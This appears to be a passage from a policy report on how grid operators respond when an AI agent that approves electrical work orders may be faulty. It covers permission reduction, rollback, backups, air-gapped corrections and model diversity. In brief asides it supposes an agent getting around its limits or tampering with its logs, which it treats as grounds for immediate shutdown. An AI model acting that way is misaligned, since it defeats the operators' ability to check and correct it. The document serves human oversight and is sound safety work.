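When A's first warning arrived, B's agent had made no known mistakes, and B's operator had to act before its staff could finish any tests. The operator could take away some of the agent's permissions, stop giving it the affected task, hand that task to a backup, or stop the work entirely. Each step is more disruptive than the one before and needs better evidence.

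### Four steps and the evidence for each

| Step | What B does | Evidence that justifies it | Cost if the warning proves false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce permissions | The agent recommends an answer, but only a person can approve an order | A credible warning about a component that B has or can't rule out having | Time spent checking; slower approvals |
| Suspend the affected task | Staff decide the orders themselves, and the agent keeps its other work | A copy of B's agent repeats A's mistake, or staff find unsafe approvals in B | Much more staff time; a backlog |
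| Switch to a backup | Another model or program takes over the task | Tests confirm the fault in B, the repair will take longer than staff can cover, and the backup passes the cases that the agent failed | Setting up and testing; the backup's own mistakes |
| Stop entirely | Crews do only emergency jobs that a senior engineer has approved | The agent gets around its limits, nobody can trust its logs, or no backup passes | Postponed maintenance, which can itself cause equipment to fail |

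B doesn't have to take these steps in order. If the agent tampers with its logs, B should stop it at once, because a person checking its recommendations may rely on those logs. The American incident practices of October 2026 call for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity, failed controls and tampering with monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

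To reduce the agent's permissions, B has to change what the agent's credentials allow. If B only tells the agent to stop approving orders, it is relying on the model to comply. Isolating one computer may not be enough either, because an agent can reach several tools and services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop raised this problem and wanted more work on revoking agents' credentials.

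This first step is cheap enough to take on weak evidence. Suppose B's agent handles 200 orders a day, and a person needs six minutes to check one against the switching records. That comes to 140 staff-hours a week. Suppose also that a faulty agent would approve three unsafe orders a week, as A's did, that the checker would catch 90% of them, and that each one missed does as much harm, on average, as losing 5,000 staff-hours. If p is the chance that B's agent is about to start failing in this way, checking is worthwhile when

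140 < p × 3 × 0.9 × 5,000

This holds for any p above about 1%. If staff decide every order from scratch, at half an hour each, they need another 560 hours a week. Even if they make no mistakes, they prevent only the unsafe approvals that the checker would have missed, so suspending the task is worthwhile only when p is above 37%.

These figures are invented, but they show why a more specific warning is useful. If A can say that its failures involve one supplier's equipment, and that equipment appears in a tenth of B's orders, B can suspend only those orders. The extra hours then fall to 56 a week and the threshold to about 4%. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that operators who can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend much more than necessary.

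It helps to settle these choices in advance. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, recommends a decision tree that lists what an operator can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. Shelby suggests testing a system regularly on cases with known answers and switching to the backup if too many answers are wrong. B could give its agent ten invented unsafe orders every morning. If the agent had begun to approve 5% of such orders, the test would have a 40% chance of detecting this on any one morning and a 92% chance of detecting it within five mornings.

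### When going back to an earlier version works

If an update introduced the fault, B can restore the previous version, which doesn't have it. B has to undo everything the update changed. Restoring the old weights won't help if the fault is in new filter rules from the same disk. The agent may also have saved its mistakes in its memory, which B would have to clean separately.

If the fault is in the base model, replacing October's version with March's does not remove its source, because every version A's contractor has made started from the same published weights. The contractor's training may have weakened the fault more in some versions than in others, but A would have to measure that before relying on it.

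A can find out which kind of fault it has by running the failing order 50 times on the base model and on each saved version. The invented results below show how many times each one approves the order:

| | Base | March | June | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault from an update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 31 |
| Inherited fault | 27 | 34 | 29 | 32 | 31 |

A can go back to June's version if the results look like the top row, but it has no good version to go back to if they look like the bottom row. With 12 monthly versions, A can find the faulty update in at most four rounds by testing a middle version first and then halving the remaining range each time.

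Airbus faced both situations in a single recall in November 2025. A JetBlue A320 had suddenly lost altitude, injuring several passengers, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls needed. About two-thirds of the affected jets needed only the previous software version, according to Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025). TRT World's *Airbus races to restore fleet after record recall over software flaw* reports that some older jets needed a new computer. Airbus issued the recall while the link to the JetBlue incident was unproven.

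### Getting a correction to a disconnected site

The recall is also a useful precedent for repairing systems without a network connection. To protect the jets from cyberattacks, engineers install this software by cable from a device carried into the cockpit. The recall covered about 6,000 jets, half the A320 fleet. On Sunday evening, JetBlue expected to have 137 of its 150 affected jets ready by Monday.

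The delays had ordinary causes. At least one large airline had too few loading devices. Airbus didn't have full, up-to-date knowledge of which version each jet was running, and its first alert left out the serial numbers of the affected jets, so engineers took about a day to identify them. A supplier with 20 air-gapped sites could have the same trouble if it kept no record of what each site had installed.

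For B, a correction could arrive like this:

1. The supplier telephones B with the correction's version number and hash. B's staff write down the hash, so that they can check the disk against something that didn't arrive with it.
2. A courier brings the disk at once instead of waiting for the monthly delivery.
3. Staff check the signature and hash, then install the correction on a copy of the agent.
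4. They run the orders that failed, reworded versions of them, and many ordinary safe orders.
5. The corrected agent goes into service with permission only to recommend, while a person decides.
6. B restores the agent's permissions one at a time and tells the supplier which version is running and how the tests went.

Confirming that the correction worked takes more runs than finding the fault did. B's copy had approved the unsafe order in 22 of 50 runs. If the corrected copy approves it in none of 50, B can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%, and a 6% rate would be far too high for work on live lines. B would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

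B needs the reworded versions because a correction might work only for the exact wording of the original notice, and even 3,000 runs of one order would not reveal that. The safe orders test for the opposite problem, a corrected agent that rejects nearly everything.

Staff also have to replace the old version on standby servers and backup disks, or a power cut could bring the fault back. According to The Vanguard USA, the American practices advise operators to check that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent.

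### Four possible backups

| Backup | What it still shares with the failed agent | Loss of performance | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Base weights, inference engine, protocol library, documents, most training data | Usually small, but it lacks recent improvements and security fixes | Low: store the whole system and test it now and then |
| Model of another lineage | Documents, protocol library, often the inference engine, some public training text | Varies; it may handle local languages and forms badly until somebody trains it on them | High: its own training, tests and updates |
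| Conventional software | Switching records, written safety rules | Large outside its narrow task; it can look up a line but not interpret a crew's description of a job | Moderate: somebody has to revise it when the grid or the forms change |
| Trained staff | Switching records, forms, suppliers' notices | Slow, and people get tired | High: enough people, with regular practice |

The earlier version is the easiest backup to keep and also the most likely to have the same fault. A model from another lineage avoids flaws in the base weights, but an air-gapped site must have it ready beforehand. When the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, one team that had relied on it moved to another company's model within hours, according to Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency*. That team could use the new model online, whereas B would need the weights on its own machines,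 already trained on its forms and tested.

Conventional software is the best backup for the decision that failed, which was whether a line was safe to work on. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other security agencies, advises operators of physical infrastructure to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. By that standard, A and B should never have let their agents make this decision alone.

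A backup can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In one of Shelby's invented examples, a financial firm replaces its rule-based program for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old program. Shelby calls a manual backup "fictional" if nobody staffs or practises it. Deciding B's 200 daily orders by hand would take 100 hours, at half an hour each. If B kept only four dispatchers after introducing the agent, each working seven hours a day, they could decide 56 orders a day, and the other 144 would have to wait.

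### Do people lose the skills they would need?

CISA lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI but doesn't measure it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The two groups contained different patients examined at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the drop.

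Some skills seem to fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed.

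A dispatcher's job is almost entirely that kind of mental work. Checking the agent's recommendations gives dispatchers some practice, but it is easier than deciding an order unaided and may not maintain the skill. One day a month, B could have each dispatcher handle real orders without the agent, mix in a few invented unsafe ones, and record how many of those the dispatcher catches.

### One well-tested model or several?

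Engineers have argued for decades about whether to build several versions of a system or put all their effort into one good version. The 2014 survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* describes a 1997 comparison by Les Hatton, who favoured several versions, partly because nobody knew how to make a really good one. It also covers later work in which the benefits of diversity shrank over time.

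Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 14 language models with programs that people had written before such models existed. The programs were written for three tasks from a programming contest site, and a pair failed only if both programs failed on the same input. Pairing programs improved reliability, especially when they came from different sources, though the gain depended on the programming language and the settings used to generate the code. Voting also reduced failures on average in the earlier experiment with coding agents.

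Almeida and colleagues measure the gain as

R = average failure rate of the single programs ÷ failure rate of the pair

In the invented test of 2,000 work orders, A's model failed 60, the candidate from another developer failed 40, and both failed 12. R is the average of 60 and 40 divided by 12, or about 4. If the failures had been independent, R would have been about 42. A pair would also reject more safe orders, since the obvious rule is to approve an order only if both models do. If each model wrongly rejected a different 3% of safe orders, the pair would reject 6%.

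The main argument for using one model is cost. Each version needs its own testing, maintenance and installation, which stay expensive even when the code is cheap. Every extra model also adds its own flaws and leaves the same specialists less time to find each one. The second model may also be worse, and in Nogueira and colleagues' tests the best pair did no better than the best single model. There may be cheaper ways to reduce joint failures. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues in which better-trained programmers, working from stable specifications, produced far fewer such failures.

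The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Suppose ten countries can either share one well-tested model or split evenly across five models that each get less testing. Less testing doubles the small mistakes and raises each model's yearly chance of a serious fault from 1% to 2%. A serious fault stops every country using that model. With five models, one in ten serious faults comes from something all the models share and stops all ten countries.

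| | One model | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Small mistakes per country per year | 10 | 20 |
| Serious failures per year, counting each country separately | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Chance per year that all ten countries fail together | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average yearly damage, if damage grows with the square of the number of countries that fail together | 1 | 0.56 |

One model is better for small mistakes, and also for serious ones if ten countries failing together is only ten times as bad as one failing alone. For power grids, it is probably much worse than that, because neighbours can lend crews and electricity to two countries but not to all ten at once. On the squared measure in the last row, five models do about half as much damage as one. They lose that advantage if thinner testing raises each model's chance of a serious fault above about 3.6%.

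Sharing a base also saves less testing than it might seem to, because A and B have each trained their own derivative and have to test it separately. They already do much of the work that having two models would require. A shared base does have the advantage that its other users may help bring faults to light sooner, but this didn't help with the equipment notice until A's agent had failed.

### What A and B should do

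If the tests in countries C and D turn out as the investigators predicted, the failure needs both the supplier's notice and a flaw inherited from the base model. In that case, going back to an earlier version won't help A.

Both countries should put a conventional program between the agent and the work order that refuses any job on a line listed as live, whatever the agent recommends. If the program can't match an order to a line, a dispatcher decides. The agent can keep sorting requests and drafting schedules. Both countries should also remove the notice from their agents' search indexes and keep a person approving every order until a correction has passed the tests.

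At its next major upgrade, B should replace its model with the candidate from another developer. In the test, the candidate failed on fewer orders than B's current model and shared fewer failures with A's. A shouldn't adopt the same model, because the two countries would then share a base again. Neither country needs to run two models side by side. The conventional program covers the most dangerous mistake, and with one model per country the staff have time to test it properly.

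The countries will still share the protocol library, the chip maker, some inference-engine code, suppliers' notices, public training text and the engineer who visited both data centres. The new program should read the switching records without using the protocol library, and each country should write its own version.

Within each country, the agent, the program and the dispatchers will all depend on the same switching records. If a clerk lists a live line as dead, all three could approve the job. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors, including voltage readings. A crew that tests the line for voltage before touching it doesn't have to rely on the records.
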